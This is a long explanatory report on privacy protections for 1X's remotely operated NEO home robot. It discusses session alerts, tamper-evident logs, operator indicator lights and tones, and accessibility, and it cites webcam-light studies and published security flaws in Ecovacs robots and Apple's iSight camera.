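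Someone can also come home during a session. For example, the daughter's school might close early, and she might come in at 14:20 with two friends. She is unlikely to hear the robot, because 1X lists its noise level as 22 decibels, quieter than a modern refrigerator. By the time she can see its lights, its wide-angle cameras may already have her in view, so a warning has to reach her before she enters the room. A sensor on the front door could trigger a spoken announcement through NEO's speakers, or the app could message everyone who lives there when the session starts.

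Accidents are also harder to deal with when nobody is home. Road to VR imagines an operator spilling detergent or knocking over an expensive vase, or NEO slipping in a puddle left by the dog. Someone at home could wipe up the spill right away and might see how the accident happened. If the home is empty, the detergent dries on the floor, and an owner who returns to a broken vase can't tell whether the operator, the robot's own software or the dog broke it.

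### Checking on the robot from elsewhere

Technical substitutes for being home can give an absent owner some of the information and control they would have had in person. The value of these substitutes in a dispute depends on who holds the records, because the owner may be complaining about the company that keeps them.

| Substitute | Where the evidence is | Could the company alter it? |
|---|---|---|
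| Start and end alerts | On the owner's phone or in their email | It can't easily change an email after delivery, but it could fail to send one |
| Live view | Nowhere, unless someone records it | It could delay, freeze or cut the picture |
| Remote stop | In the app's history and the company's records | Yes, unless the owner keeps a separate copy |
| Replay | On the company's server, the robot or the owner's own device | Yes on its server and probably on the robot; not easily on the owner's device |
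| Session log | Usually on the company's server | Yes, unless the owner has a means of detecting changes |
| Automatic pause when a person appears | In the robot's memory, if the robot records pauses at all | Yes, through the robot's software |

Alerts are the easiest of these to provide. The owner might get one message at 14:00, when an operator connects, and another at 14:40, when the operator leaves. Designers can easily overlook the second message, but without it the owner can't tell whether the session has ended. Email or text messages are better evidence than app notifications, because an app can often remove its own notifications afterwards. A message is good evidence that a session took place, but an owner who receives none can't be sure that there was no session, because the server may not have sent one.

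A live view shows the owner what the operator sees. 1X says owners can use the app to "monitor NEO" and communicate remotely, but doesn't specify on its product page whether monitoring includes video of a session. If it does, the owner sees only what is in front of the robot. Watching a whole session also takes as long as the session itself, so an owner who does so saves little or no time. Most owners will look in for a few seconds now and then. That may still deter an operator from snooping, provided the operator can't tell when the owner is watching.

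The live picture also usually travels through the company's system, so the owner can't be sure that it is complete or current. A separate camera in the kitchen, from another manufacturer, would give the owner independent evidence and show the robot from the outside. But it would also put one more camera in the home and give one more company access to it. The camera can also lose its connection when the owner needs it, and the owner can't tell from a gap in the recording what happened during that time.

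An owner who ends a session from another city can't check the state in which the robot has left the home. If the owner cuts the connection while the operator is filling the sink, the water keeps running, and the operator can no longer see the kitchen or move the robot to turn it off. A refrigerator or back door left open would cause similar problems. Before a robot works in an empty home, its own software should at least be able to turn off water and close any doors it has opened, so that the owner can end a session without risking a flood.

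The owner could also take control of the robot remotely. Road to VR suggests using this to find lost keys, check that the back door is locked or look in on the dog. The owner could even turn off the tap, if they have a headset available.

Replay lets the owner watch the session later, either at double speed or by skipping to a particular moment, such as when a vase fell. At 5 megabits a second, a reasonable rate for high-definition video, a forty-minute session is about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory card in the robot or a computer in the home.

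A recording made to protect the household also exposes it, for instance if police get a search warrant for the video. A company that keeps no video has none to hand over, but it also can't help an owner prove who broke something. Encrypting the recording with a key that only the owner has would partly solve this. The company could then store the file without being able to watch it, and the owner could unlock it for a complaint. The company's system should also delete the recording automatically after a week or two if nobody complains.

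1X has not made clear whether owners will get a replay. The company trains its software on recordings of Expert sessions, so it could have footage of a session when the owner has none.

A session log takes up far less space and reveals far less about the home. It might record that operator 212 connected at 14:00 to fold laundry, entered the living room and the bedroom, opened two drawers and left at 14:38. If only the company has a copy, it can alter the log, but a fairly simple method makes changes visible. Software can compute a fingerprint of any text, a short code that changes completely if even one character is different. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, and the owner's phone saves the newest fingerprint after every session. If someone at the company later changes Thursday's end time from 15:10 to 14:40, the fingerprint of that entry changes. Every later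 entry then has to change as well, and the last fingerprint no longer matches the one on the phone.

This method protects entries already in the log, but it can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or that an operator connected without leaving one. If the robot numbers its sessions, an owner who sees 41, 42 and 44 can tell that one is missing, but the company also writes the numbering software and could let a session go unnumbered.

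The home router offers a partial check from outside, since forty minutes of video would show up as a large upload from the robot. But NEO could send the same video over its 5G connection, bypassing the router. A large upload also doesn't prove that an operator was connected, because the robot may be sending training data or a software report.

An automatic pause would be the most useful substitute when someone comes home unexpectedly. The robot's own software would look for people in the picture. When it found one, it would stop the arms, cut the operator's video and announce that a remote session was under way. The session would resume only if the person in the room agreed. The absent owner's approval shouldn't be enough, because the owner can't see who has come in or what they are doing. 1X's product page doesn't list such a pause. The company has promised to blur people in the picture,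 but blurring doesn't stop a stranger from steering the robot while someone is in the room.

Software that looks for people will make mistakes. It may stop the robot for a coat on a hook or an actor on television, and a robot that stops every few minutes won't finish the laundry. It may also miss a sick child lying under a blanket. Even when it works, if detection takes half a second, the operator has already seen half a second of video, which is enough to recognise someone. A signal from the front door can pause the session before the person comes into view, but it doesn't help with someone who was already home, so a robot would need both the door signal and the detection software.

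### Other strangers in the house

According to BGR, defenders of remotely operated robots argue that people already give up some privacy when they hire a housekeeper, an electrician or a plumber. Many households also give a cleaner a key and leave for work. For them, an Expert session would replace one stranger in an empty home with another. Fortune puts the average price of a housekeeper in the United States at about $170 to $220 a visit. At the upper rate, weekly visits cost as much as a NEO after 91 visits, or about 21 months. This comparison favors the robot because it assumes that NEO gets as much done in a week as a housekeeper does in a visit.

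In some respects the operator is less of a risk than a cleaner. The operator can't pocket a ring, because the robot and the ring both stay in the house. A company can also record everything an operator does, while a cleaner usually works unobserved.

But a household normally chooses its cleaner, often on a friend's recommendation, and the same person comes every week and has a local reputation to lose. The robot's operator may be someone different each time, and the household may never learn their name. A cleaner who reads a letter on the desk remembers some of it, but an operator's headset may show an image of the letter that someone can save. Critics of the robots can add a point from BGR's article, that even careful vetting of operators doesn't remove the risk of hacking. The robot also stays in the house, with its cameras and internet connection, after a cleaner would have gone home.

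If a family schedules its chores for when everyone is out, its booking history becomes a fairly accurate record of when the house is empty, which most cleaners never write down. That record is linked to an address and to a list of people wealthy enough to spend $20,000 on a robot, so a burglar could use it without seeing any video. The company needs the time of a future session to staff it, but it has much less need for the exact time a year later. It could delete the exact times from its own servers once the period for complaints has passed and leave the full history on the owner's phone.

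## What lights and sounds tell people at home

An indicator on a home robot has to show people what they can't learn by watching the robot work. A teenager who walks into the kitchen while a robot is emptying the dishwasher can see that it is on. She can't tell whether software or an operator is moving its arms, because the plates go into the cupboard either way. She also can't tell whether anyone is saving the video.

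A person at home may want to know whether the robot is on, whether it is recording, and whether an operator is watching or moving it. The operator can be absent, only watching, or watching and moving the robot, and in each case someone may or may not be saving the video. A robot that is switched on can therefore be in six conditions. A light that is only on or off can divide them into just two groups, so the designer has to choose which distinction it shows.

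| What is happening | "Robot on" light | "Recording" light | "Operator connected" light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works alone, nobody saves the video | On | Off | Off |
| Robot works alone, company saves the video | On | On | Off |
| Operator only watches, nobody saves the video | On | Off | On |
| Operator only watches, company saves the video | On | On | On |
| Operator moves the robot, nobody saves the video | On | Off | On |
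| Operator moves the robot, company saves the video | On | On | On |

Even all three lights together would look the same whether the operator was moving the robot or only watching. This hardly matters for privacy, since the operator sees the same kitchen either way, but it matters for safety because someone within reach of the robot's arms should know that a remote operator is moving the arms. Without a light, an operator who is only watching is the hardest to detect, because a robot standing still in a corner looks idle.

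A light that shows when a camera is active, like the one on a laptop, would be of little use on NEO. The robot needs its cameras to navigate, so the light would be on whenever the robot was working, and people would soon stop looking at it. A recording light is more informative, but when it is off, people may assume that nobody is watching, even though an operator can watch live video without it being saved. A light that shows when an operator is connected prevents that mistake, but it stays off while the robot collects training video by itself.

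If a robot can have only one of these lights, it should probably be the one that shows an operator is connected. That light lets people in the room leave, get dressed or stop talking when a stranger starts watching. The owner can manage recording in the settings, though the other people at home can't.

A single light can convey more by changing colour or flashing, but only to people who know what the signals mean, which excludes a plumber who has never seen the robot before.

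### NEO's ear rings

NEO has a ring of light on each side of its head, where a person's ears would be. 1X's *Introducing NEO Gamma* (2025) said the rings on an earlier version of the robot provided "real-time visual feedback". Dezeen's *Scandi robot servant Neo Gamma is dressed head-to-toe in beige knitwear* compared them to the lights on Amazon's Alexa devices and reported that they show when the robot is talking and listening. 1X's product page for the version now on order says the "Emotive Ear Rings" communicate the robot's "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)". None of these descriptions mentions an operator.

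The claim that the rings signal remote control comes from press reports, which differ in the details. According to BGR, the ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over. SMARTmania reports that the rings glow in a different colour while the Expert is connected, but doesn't name the colour. Happy Mag's *This new 20K robot can do your dishes* describes flashing rings. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* says that, according to 1X, the rings "light up" when remote control is active.

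All four reports could be right, since a ring that flashes blue also lights up in a different colour. They could also all be based on the same company statement, which would make them effectively one source.

People in a household need to know exactly what each light signal means. If the rings glow while NEO listens to a question, a glow alone can't show that an operator is connected. If they also flash when the battery is low, people who see that warning every evening will stop reacting to flashes, including those that mean a stranger is watching.

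The robot may also have two messages to show on the same lights at once, as when the battery runs low while an operator is folding laundry. The operator signal should then take precedence, especially since 1X says NEO plugs itself in when it needs charging, so nobody at home has to act. The company's description of the rings doesn't give an order of precedence.

The rings are high enough for people to see over a table or a sofa, unlike a light on a robot vacuum. But because they are on the sides of the head, they are easiest to see from the side. Someone standing directly in front of the robot, where the cameras have the best view, may see little more than the edges of the rings.

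### What colours mean on other machines

Engineered Arts, a British maker of humanoid robots, publishes a full list of what the light colours on its robot's head mean. In telepresence mode the lights turn cyan, so anyone who knows the list can tell from across a room that a remote operator is taking control. Soft green means the robot is starting up, cool white that it is active, warm orange that it is in manual mode and bright red that it has stopped. Pink, yellow and purple stand for three ways of interacting with people.

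The robot uses eight colours for nine conditions, though the company's documentation describes them as easy to recognise. Bright red also appears when the motors have switched off because the laser scanner has detected something inside the robot's safety zone. A visiting grandmother can't be expected to memorise such a list the way trained staff can. About one man in twelve has trouble telling certain colours apart. To some of these men, blue-green light looks close to white, so they could mistake a remote session for ordinary activity.

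Meta's Quest Pro headset uses a simpler code for a similar problem. It has outward-facing sensors that can pick up people near the wearer, and Meta says a white light on the front comes on whenever these sensors are active. If the wearer turns on Passthrough, which shows them their surroundings, a blue light warns people nearby that they may appear in the wearer's display. The colors distinguish a machine sensing the room from a person who may be looking at it, and a home robot needs to make the same distinction.

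But blue is also close to the light blue that Pollmann's *Operation mode on* recommends for showing that a robot is switched on. This design guideline, published by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAO, recommends a separate status light that glows steadily in white, light yellow or light blue. The guideline, which Pollmann rates as tentative, favours these colours because they don't attract attention. That suits a light that stays on all day, but people are supposed to notice an operator signal.

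| Colour | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan | Engineered Arts robot | A remote operator is taking control |
| Blue | NEO, according to BGR | A remote operator has permission to take over |
| Blue | Meta Quest Pro | People nearby may appear in the wearer's display |
| White | Meta Quest Pro | The outward-facing sensors are active |
| Cool white | Engineered Arts robot | The robot is active |
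| White, light yellow or light blue | Pollmann's recommendation | The robot is on |

A visitor who knows some of these products still can't be sure what a blue light on an unfamiliar robot means. A card by the front door explaining what the robot's light colours mean would be a makeshift remedy. A small display on the robot's chest that reads "operator watching" would be better, because people would see the explanation when they needed it.

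### How many people notice a light

The best evidence on whether people notice such lights comes from laptops. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody’s Watching Me?*, tested the small light beside a webcam on 98 people in a university laboratory. The participants believed the study was about how people perform computer tasks. Each sat at a laptop with a blue light next to the lens and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and the light came on. They then did a short test on paper, still seated in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

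Afterwards the researchers asked the 98 participants whether anything unexpected had happened. Twenty-seven mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper test. When they could choose from a list of possible events, 44 (45 per cent) reported the light during the computer task and 5 (5 per cent) during the paper test. The list may have prompted a few false memories, but the recordings show a similar difference. Of the 94 people who let the researchers use their videos, 46 looked into the camera during the computer task and 4 during the paper test.

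Only 5 per cent of these people noticed the light, although they were still at the computer and it was directly in front of them. The rest missed it because they were looking down at a sheet of paper. With a sample of this size, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 11 per cent, which is still low. The experiment didn't test people on the other side of the room, who would presumably be no more likely to notice a small light.

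People who noticed the light didn't always understand what it meant. Of the 44 people who reported the light during the computer task, 20 did not report that the webcam had recorded them. Some may not have realised that they could tick more than one answer. But the same problem appeared in the researchers' earlier online survey of 492 people. Nineteen said that their webcam light had come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of them attributed this to normal behaviour or human error. The other had a computer virus that demanded money and turned on the camera to frighten its victims.

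In a second experiment with 81 people, Portnoff and colleagues tried a much stronger signal. Everyone watched a talk and then took the paper test. For 44 of them, a translucent red camera symbol filled the screen and blinked three times whenever the webcam came on, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. The other 37 had only the usual blue light.

| Answers chosen from a list | Blue light only | Blue light and red symbol |
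|---|---|---|
| Noticed the signal while watching the talk | 41% | 93% |
| Noticed the signal during the paper test | 5% | 59% |
| Reported a recording while watching the talk | 38% | 25% |
| Reported a recording during the paper test | 5% | 18% |

The symbol made people far more likely to notice that something had happened, but not reliably more likely to realise that the camera was recording. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Several participants remembered red arrows or shapes instead of a camera. The researchers suggest that a webcam light shaped like a video camera might be easier to understand, but they didn't test one.

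The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Blinking alone may not be enough. In a small trial, the researchers found no significant improvement when they made the ordinary light blink once every two seconds. They suspect that faster blinking would have worked better, so the speed could matter if NEO's rings do flash.

### From a laptop to a robot that walks

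These percentages can't be applied directly to NEO. A humanoid robot walking through the living room attracts far more attention than a small light above a screen, and anyone who looks at its head will probably see the rings. The light in the laboratory also came on for only ten seconds, while a session may last forty minutes, so someone who misses the start has many more chances to notice. The household may also be expecting the session, whereas the participants had no reason to think about the webcam.

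Other differences make a robot's light less effective. A laptop user normally faces the light, but a robot can stand behind someone or come around a corner with its cameras already pointing into the room. In the laptop recordings, everyone who looked into the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds, which suggests that the change from dark to lit drew their attention. Someone who enters the room mid-session misses that change and may assume that the robot's ears are always blue.

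People will also get used to the robot. The laboratory participants saw each signal once or twice, while a family with a weekly session will see the rings change colour about fifty times a year. Results from Portnoff and colleagues may hint at the effect of familiarity. Across both experiments, 24 people said a webcam had previously turned on unexpectedly. Only 5 of them (21 per cent) noticed the signal during the computer task, compared with 81 of the 143 (57 per cent) who had not experienced this. The researchers suspect that some other difference between the groups explains the result, and 24 people are too few to be sure. Still, the result does not support the hope that people become more watchful with experience.

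In the laptop recordings, the researchers could also see who had noticed the light because the webcam was already filming them when they looked up. A brighter light would not solve this problem. If the light and camera come on together, even people who react quickly are filmed for the first few seconds, so the signal has to start before the operator can see anything.

### Ringing before the video opens

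Sound can reach people who are looking elsewhere or are in the next room. Portnoff and colleagues suggest it for people who are near their computer but not using it, and point out that it fails for those who wear headphones, have muted the device or have hearing problems. A robot can avoid some of these failures because it doesn't need to share a volume setting with films and games. NEO has the necessary hardware. 1X described three speakers in NEO Gamma, one in the chest for speech and two in the hips for music and sound effects that carry in all directions. The company didn't mention a sound that announces an operator.

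The simplest audible signal is a tone that plays when the operator connects. It lasts a second and disturbs people very little but, as with a light that comes on with the camera, the operator sees the room while people are still working out what the signal means.

A ring before the video opens works more like a doorbell. The robot then waits perhaps 20 seconds before letting the operator see, which gives people time to pull on a dressing gown, turn a letter face down or say "not now". In a forty-minute session, this adds less than one per cent to the operator's time. The wait is only useful if the operator can't hear through the microphones either, because people will use it to discuss whether they mind.

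A ring is easy to mistake for an oven timer or a phone, so a spoken announcement should follow it. The robot could say, "A person at 1X will soon see and hear you through this robot. Say stop to refuse." This takes about seven seconds at a normal speaking pace. Many of the laboratory participants were unsure what the blue light and the red symbol meant, but even a guest who has never seen the robot can understand the announcement. The robot would then have to accept "stop" from guests as well.

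Spoken announcements work only for people who know the language, so a household with a Spanish-speaking cleaner would need them in Spanish too. NEO also chats and tells jokes, and people who hear it talk all day may not listen closely to an announcement. Using a distinct voice only for announcements would help. NEO can also serve as a Bluetooth speaker, so it would have to stop any music before making an announcement.

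### Sounds during a session

An announcement at the start of a session doesn't help someone who comes in fifteen minutes later. A tone that repeats throughout the session would, but halving the average wait for the next tone doubles the number of tones. With a tone every five minutes, a forty-minute session has eight tones, and someone who comes in at a random moment waits two and a half minutes on average to hear one. With a tone every minute, the average wait falls to 30 seconds, but the household hears 40 tones.

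Most of those tones would signal something people already knew. It would be better to repeat the signal when someone new needs to hear it, for instance when the front door opens or the robot is about to enter another room. NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second and can cross a four-metre room in about three seconds, so a tone that sounds as it enters gives the people inside almost no time to react. The robot should stop outside with its cameras turned away, sound the tone and wait a moment before entering.

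The robot should also make a sound when a session ends. Otherwise, people who heard the announcement have to check the light to know that the operator has gone, and someone in the next room may keep whispering long after the session is over. A short falling tone would be enough if it is clearly different from the one at the start.

How annoying these signals are depends mostly on how often operators connect. For one booked session a week, a ring, a sentence and a closing tone take up less than half a minute of the household's time, which seems reasonable for knowing that a stranger is looking into the kitchen. But if a robot folding laundry needs ten seconds of help several times an evening, a seven-second announcement before each connection would last nearly as long as the help and could wake a baby, so the owner would soon want to turn it off.

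For such short sessions, the robot could make the full announcement once, when the folding starts, and then sound a brief tone each time an operator connects. The tone alone is fair only to people who heard the announcement, so if someone else comes into the room, the robot should repeat the announcement before the next connection. It could lower the volume at night, but a household that wants complete silence after nine o'clock would do better to have no sessions after nine than silent ones.

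### People who can't see or hear the signal

A coloured ring is no use to a blind person, and a quiet robot may make the problem worse. 1X advertised a 10-decibel noise reduction as an improvement in NEO Gamma. That makes a machine sound roughly half as loud, which most people will welcome, but a blind person may rely on motor noise to know where the robot is. If the robot is quiet and its only indicator is a light, they may not know that it is in the room or that someone is watching through it.

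Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, interviewed 17 legally blind people, 13 with little or no vision and four with low vision, about robot vacuums, delivery robots and drones. Participants had trouble controlling robots, locating them and keeping track of what the robots were doing, because the machines gave too little nonvisual feedback. Meeting other people's robots confused and sometimes frightened them. They worried about tripping and about robots breaking their canes, confusing their guide dogs or intruding on their personal space.

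The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because Bhat and Zhao recruited through an organisation of blind people and selected those who already had experience with robots. None of the three kinds of robot was a humanoid with a remote operator, but difficulty tracking a robot's status would be a more serious problem with NEO, since its status includes whether a stranger is watching through its cameras. A blind person also can't see where the cameras are pointing and step out of view.

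Blind people would therefore need more than a tone at the start. They would need to be able to ask the robot at any time where it is, which way it is facing and whether anyone is connected, and the robot itself should answer aloud. A quiet sound while the robot is moving would help them locate it. Sighted members of the household may find that sound irritating, so people should be able to turn it on and off without affecting the operator signal. People with low vision may notice that the rings are lit but not what colour they are, which is a good reason to combine colour with a pattern of flashes.

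Deaf people have to rely on the rings, which they can see only when they are looking at the robot, and Portnoff and colleagues' paper test shows how easily people miss a light when they are busy with something else. Many deaf people already use doorbells that flash a lamp or make a phone vibrate. A robot could use the same equipment to announce an operator before the video opens. A vibrating watch would also reach someone who is both deaf and blind, if the pattern differed from that of an ordinary message.

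These aids work for people who live in the home and have set them up, but a deaf guest's watch isn't connected to the owner's robot. For guests, the robot could hold up one hand during the waiting period and show the announcement as text. A guest facing the other way would still miss this, so the robot should not take silence to mean that everyone has received the message. It could wait until its onboard software detects that each person in the room has looked towards it or responded. If a guest were asleep on the sofa, the operator would have to stay disconnected.

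## Whether an indicator can be trusted

Someone who sees that the robot's operator light is off and carries on getting dressed is trusting that nobody is watching. That trust is justified only if the light works, every route by which pictures can leave the robot switches it on, and nobody can switch it off while one of those routes is open. Even then, a dark light shows only that nobody is watching at that moment, because a robot can save video and upload it later.

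An indicator lamp that has failed looks the same as one that is off because no operator is connected. A working lamp can also be dark for several reasons. According to *Light Ring*, a page in the manual for Universal Robots' industrial arms, a dark ring means the arm has no power, and the possible causes include a fault, a rule violation and a loading screen.

One remedy is to reverse the signal, so that a lamp glows while no operator is connected and goes out when one connects. A burnt-out lamp then causes a false alarm instead of false reassurance. But people soon stop noticing a light that is on all day, so this works better for someone who wants to check before undressing than for someone who needs a warning. The robot could also measure the current through an ordinary warning lamp and refuse the session if none flows.

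### Lights and warnings set by software

In the simplest design, the robot's main computer controls the light. Separate instructions start the operator's video and turn on the light, so either can happen without the other. If the lighting program has crashed, or an engineer connects through a maintenance tool that doesn't turn on the light, someone can see the room while the light stays off. An intruder who controls the main computer can also switch the light off.

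Spoken warnings have the same weakness. Robots from Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums and lawnmowers, play audio files to tell people that the camera is on. NVD's *CVE-2024-52328 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, reports that the robots store these files insecurely. An intruder with access to the robot's files can delete or change the warning, so people may not know they are on camera. The Spanish version of the entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52328* (2025), lists the Deebot 900, N8 and T8 among the affected models.

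The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 1.8 out of 10, partly because an intruder must already have extensive access to the robot to exploit it. The score makes sense for the flaw by itself, but a household needs the warning most when someone has already broken in. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* reports that two security researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, were able to break in and gain full control of the robots' operating system.

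Strangers took over Ecovacs robots in several American homes in 2024. heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* describes what happened to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota. In May, his Deebot X2 started making noises like a broken radio signal, and his app showed that a stranger was using the live camera and the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot. Almost at once, someone began shouting racist abuse through its speaker at him, his wife and their 13-year-old son. Owners in Los Angeles and El Paso had similar experiences.

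Neither heise online nor Kaspersky reports whether these robots played their camera warning or whether the intruders had tampered with it. The cases therefore show that strangers could watch and steer the robots, but not that anyone used the flaw in the warning. Swenson said he was glad the intruders had made themselves known, because being watched secretly would have been much worse. Kaspersky points out that nobody knows how many robots strangers accessed, partly because owners may not notice, and so not report, a quiet intruder.

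Ecovacs had some notice of the problem. Giese and braelynn had presented *Sucking dust and cutting grass*, their research on its robots, at a conference in Hamburg the previous December, and they say they warned the company before going public. One weakness was that only the phone app checked the PIN meant to protect the video. Ecovacs later said it had fixed this and promised a further update for the X2 in November. Giese considered the fix insufficient.

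A light can also be off because an authorized user has turned it off. Universal Robots lets users change or disable the light ring on its arms. That is reasonable in a factory, where an engineer may want the ring to match the other machines and can train the staff. At home, the owner usually controls the settings, but the other people in the house need the signal most. An owner who turns off the light can pilot the robot around the house without the family knowing.

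In *iSeeYou*, a study of laptop cameras, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) give another reason to object to settings that turn off a camera's indicator light. Their example is a Logitech webcam that lets its user turn off the light, and they argue that malicious software can then turn it off too. They find one argument for a hidden camera fairly persuasive, which is that it can photograph someone who steals the laptop. The owner of a stolen $20,000 robot might want the same, but the robot could report its location without secretly filming anyone.

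### A light wired to the camera

If the indicator light and the camera share a power supply, software can't turn on one without the other. The camera can still be on with no visible light if the lamp fails, or if someone covers it with tape or opens the case and cuts a wire.

The design works only if the light is wired to a signal that the camera can't ignore. Apple's first built-in iSight camera, used in laptops and desktops until roughly 2008, had a light controlled by the signal that put its image sensor on standby. When the signal stopped, the sensor sent pictures and the light came on. But software could change the camera's settings so that the sensor ignored the signal, and Brocker and Checkoway built a demonstration that recorded video with the light off. The program had to be running on the computer already, but it didn't need administrator rights. They tested only this generation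 of camera and make no claim about later ones.

They reported the problem to Apple in July 2013. Apple's staff followed up several times but didn't tell them of any planned fix.

People who spied on others through hacked webcams apparently did not know about this weakness. In one forum discussion that Brocker and Checkoway quote, a member asked whether the light could be disabled, and others answered that it was built into the hardware. One suggested telling victims that the camera was updating. A buyer who is told that a light is "hardware-controlled" therefore also needs to know which signal or power supply controls it.

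The affected computers included laptops that the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students in 2008. Over 18 months, school officials used remote administration software to take more than 30,000 pictures through the cameras. They didn't bypass the light, which flashed briefly with every picture. The flashes were the first sign of what was happening, but they didn't show who was taking the pictures or why. Some teachers were worried enough to cover the cameras on their own laptops.

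Brocker and Checkoway describe several safer ways to wire a laptop's camera light. The light can share a power line with the light-sensitive part of the sensor. It can instead depend on a line that holds the whole sensor in reset, but the camera then needs a moment to reload its settings before each use. A simple circuit can also switch on the light whenever the sensor has sent picture data in the last few milliseconds, but software can change what some sensors' output signals mean, which would bring back the iSight's weakness. The power line is the safest of these choices for a laptop, because no setting lets a sensor work without electricity.

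### When the camera is always on

Gadget Review notes that NEO's operator sees through the same cameras that the robot uses to navigate, so a light wired to the cameras' power supply would be on during every chore, with or without an operator.

Such a light could still be useful when the robot is resting. If NEO switched off its cameras while charging, the light being off would mean the robot couldn't see. Someone walking past it to the bathroom at night could rely on that without knowing anything about sessions.

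During a chore, the household needs to know whether video is leaving the home or remote commands are arriving. Neither has a dedicated wire, because both pass through the same network chip as the robot's other data, such as error reports and replies to the app. Software compresses and encrypts the video before the chip sends it, and the electronics can't distinguish a picture of the kitchen from a battery report.

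A separate protected controller is a small chip that runs its own program. Only this chip can set the operator light, so an intruder who takes over the main computer can't change the light directly. But the chip has to detect an operator's connection itself. If it relies on the main computer to report the connection, the intruder can withhold the report and the light will stay off.

A chip between the main computer and the network chips could measure how much data leaves the robot and turn on the light when uploads exceed a limit, such as 500 kilobits a second. Live video at 5 megabits a second would be far above that limit. A large error report might cause a false alarm, which does little harm. But the chip would miss a 50-kilobyte photograph sent every ten seconds, which averages only 40 kilobits a second, and compressed speech, which needs about 24. With a much lower limit, the light would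 come on so often that people would ignore it. The chip would also have to monitor NEO's 5G connection as well as its Wi-Fi.

The controller's program needs protection too. The iSight's small processor loaded its program from the laptop at each start and had no way to block a replacement. Brocker and Checkoway recommend storing the program in the camera at the factory and having the chip reject any update without a valid digital signature. They also advise requiring administrator rights even to request an update. The same measures would suit a robot's light controller, but the manufacturer would presumably hold the signing key and could still change what the light does.

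An indicator light would be more reliable if operators had a separate camera that shared the light's power supply and stayed off outside sessions. The navigation cameras would feed a processor that could send the main computer distances and the outlines of obstacles, but not pictures. No picture could then leave the robot while the light was off, even if an intruder controlled the main computer.

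This design would make the robot more expensive, since it needs at least one more camera and a separate processor. Software that recognises a crumpled shirt or a dirty plate needs detailed pictures, so the isolated processor would have to do much of the robot's visual work. Companies that want training video could no longer collect it while the robot worked by itself unless they switched on the operator camera, which would also turn on the light, though households might consider this limit an advantage.

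Remote movement is harder to connect to a light. An arm motor receives the same kind of commands from the robot's software whether an operator is steering or the robot is working alone, so a chip beside the motor can't detect which is happening. Designers could make the robot accept remote commands only through a separate receiver that shares its power with the light. This would protect against faults and cases the designers overlooked, but an intruder who controlled the main computer could bring in commands over the ordinary network connection and pass them off as the robot's own.

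### How far NEO's rings can be trusted

1X introduced the ear rings on NEO Gamma as part of a "consumer-friendly domestic design" meant to improve communication, not as a security device. Since the rings also show other information, such as the battery level, they can't simply share the cameras' power supply. Either the main computer or a separate controller sets them, but the published descriptions don't specify which.

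There appears to be no public independent test of whether NEO's rings always light up during a remote session. It is also unclear whether the rings change when the owner is piloting the robot, which may matter more to a teenager than whether a 1X employee is piloting it.

A reviewer could test part of this without opening the robot by filming the rings with a separate camera for a week, recording the robot's network traffic, and looking for large uploads while the rings show no operator. They would have to do the test somewhere without mobile reception, so that NEO couldn't use its 5G connection instead. The test might reveal an ordinary fault, but a week without errors wouldn't show what an intruder could do. To find that out, someone would have to examine the robot's electronics and try to change the lights through its software, as Brocker and Checkoway did with the laptop camera.

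### Shutters, turned heads and switches

People can check that a lens is covered without trusting the robot's software. The cover also prevents the operator from seeing, whereas a light only indicates that someone may be looking. However, covering the lens takes away abilities the robot needs for its work.

| Measure | What the robot can't do meanwhile | Microphones |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated shutter over each lens | Walk or handle objects safely, if it relies on its cameras | Still on |
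| Robot turns to face a wall | Work in the rest of the room | Still on |
| Cameras fold into the head | The same as with a shutter | Still on, unless folding also cuts their power |
| Switch that cuts Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G | Get remote help, send alerts or receive commands from the app | Still on, but no sound can leave by radio |
| Switch that cuts cameras and microphones | See the room or hear someone say "stop" | Off |
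| Main power switch | Anything | Off |

A shutter gives the strongest protection if it can only be moved by hand. If a motor moves it, an intruder may be able to open it, though someone looking at the robot could see that the shutter was open. Folding cameras have the same weakness, and their moving parts can jam. Either would be practical while the robot is charging or the family is eating dinner, but not while the robot is loading the dishwasher, because it needs to see the plates.

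A robot can turn away without any extra parts, and people can see from across the room that it has done so. But NEO's lenses are so wide that a slight turn of the head would leave much of the room in view. To block the view, the robot would have to face a blank wall at close range, away from mirrors and dark windows. Software also controls the turn, and a robot as quiet as NEO could turn back without anyone hearing it.

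A switch that cuts the radios lets the robot keep seeing and working. This is probably the best compromise for a household that worries mainly about live operators, provided the robot's own software can do the chore without the internet. However, the owner could not stop the robot remotely, and an older person living alone would lose remote help after a fall. The robot might also record while disconnected and upload the video once the radios are back on. To prevent this, it would have to delete the recording before reconnecting, and the household would again be relying on software.

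The switch has to break the circuit itself, because a button that only signals the main computer to disconnect is no more reliable than a light the computer controls. Cutting the main power is the surest method, but the robot should sit down first so that it doesn't fall.

Owners of the hacked Ecovacs vacuums ended up using similar methods. Swenson changed his password and restarted the robot, but the intruder got back in, so he switched the robot off and left it in the garage. The owner in El Paso disconnected the power. A vacuum is small enough to carry out of the room, but a humanoid would be harder to move.

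Microphones need their own switch, since they can pick up people in rooms the cameras can't see. Cutting their power also disables the spoken "stop" command, so the robot then needs a stop button on its body that people can reach without stepping in front of a moving arm.

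## Excluding rooms and hiding people from the operator

A shutter or a power switch protects a household by taking away something the robot needs to work. No-go zones and video filters are more selective, since they close off only certain rooms or hide only parts of the picture. 1X has promised both for NEO, but the details come from press reports. Neither feature appears in the launch announcement by Jang and colleagues or in the feature list on 1X's product page.

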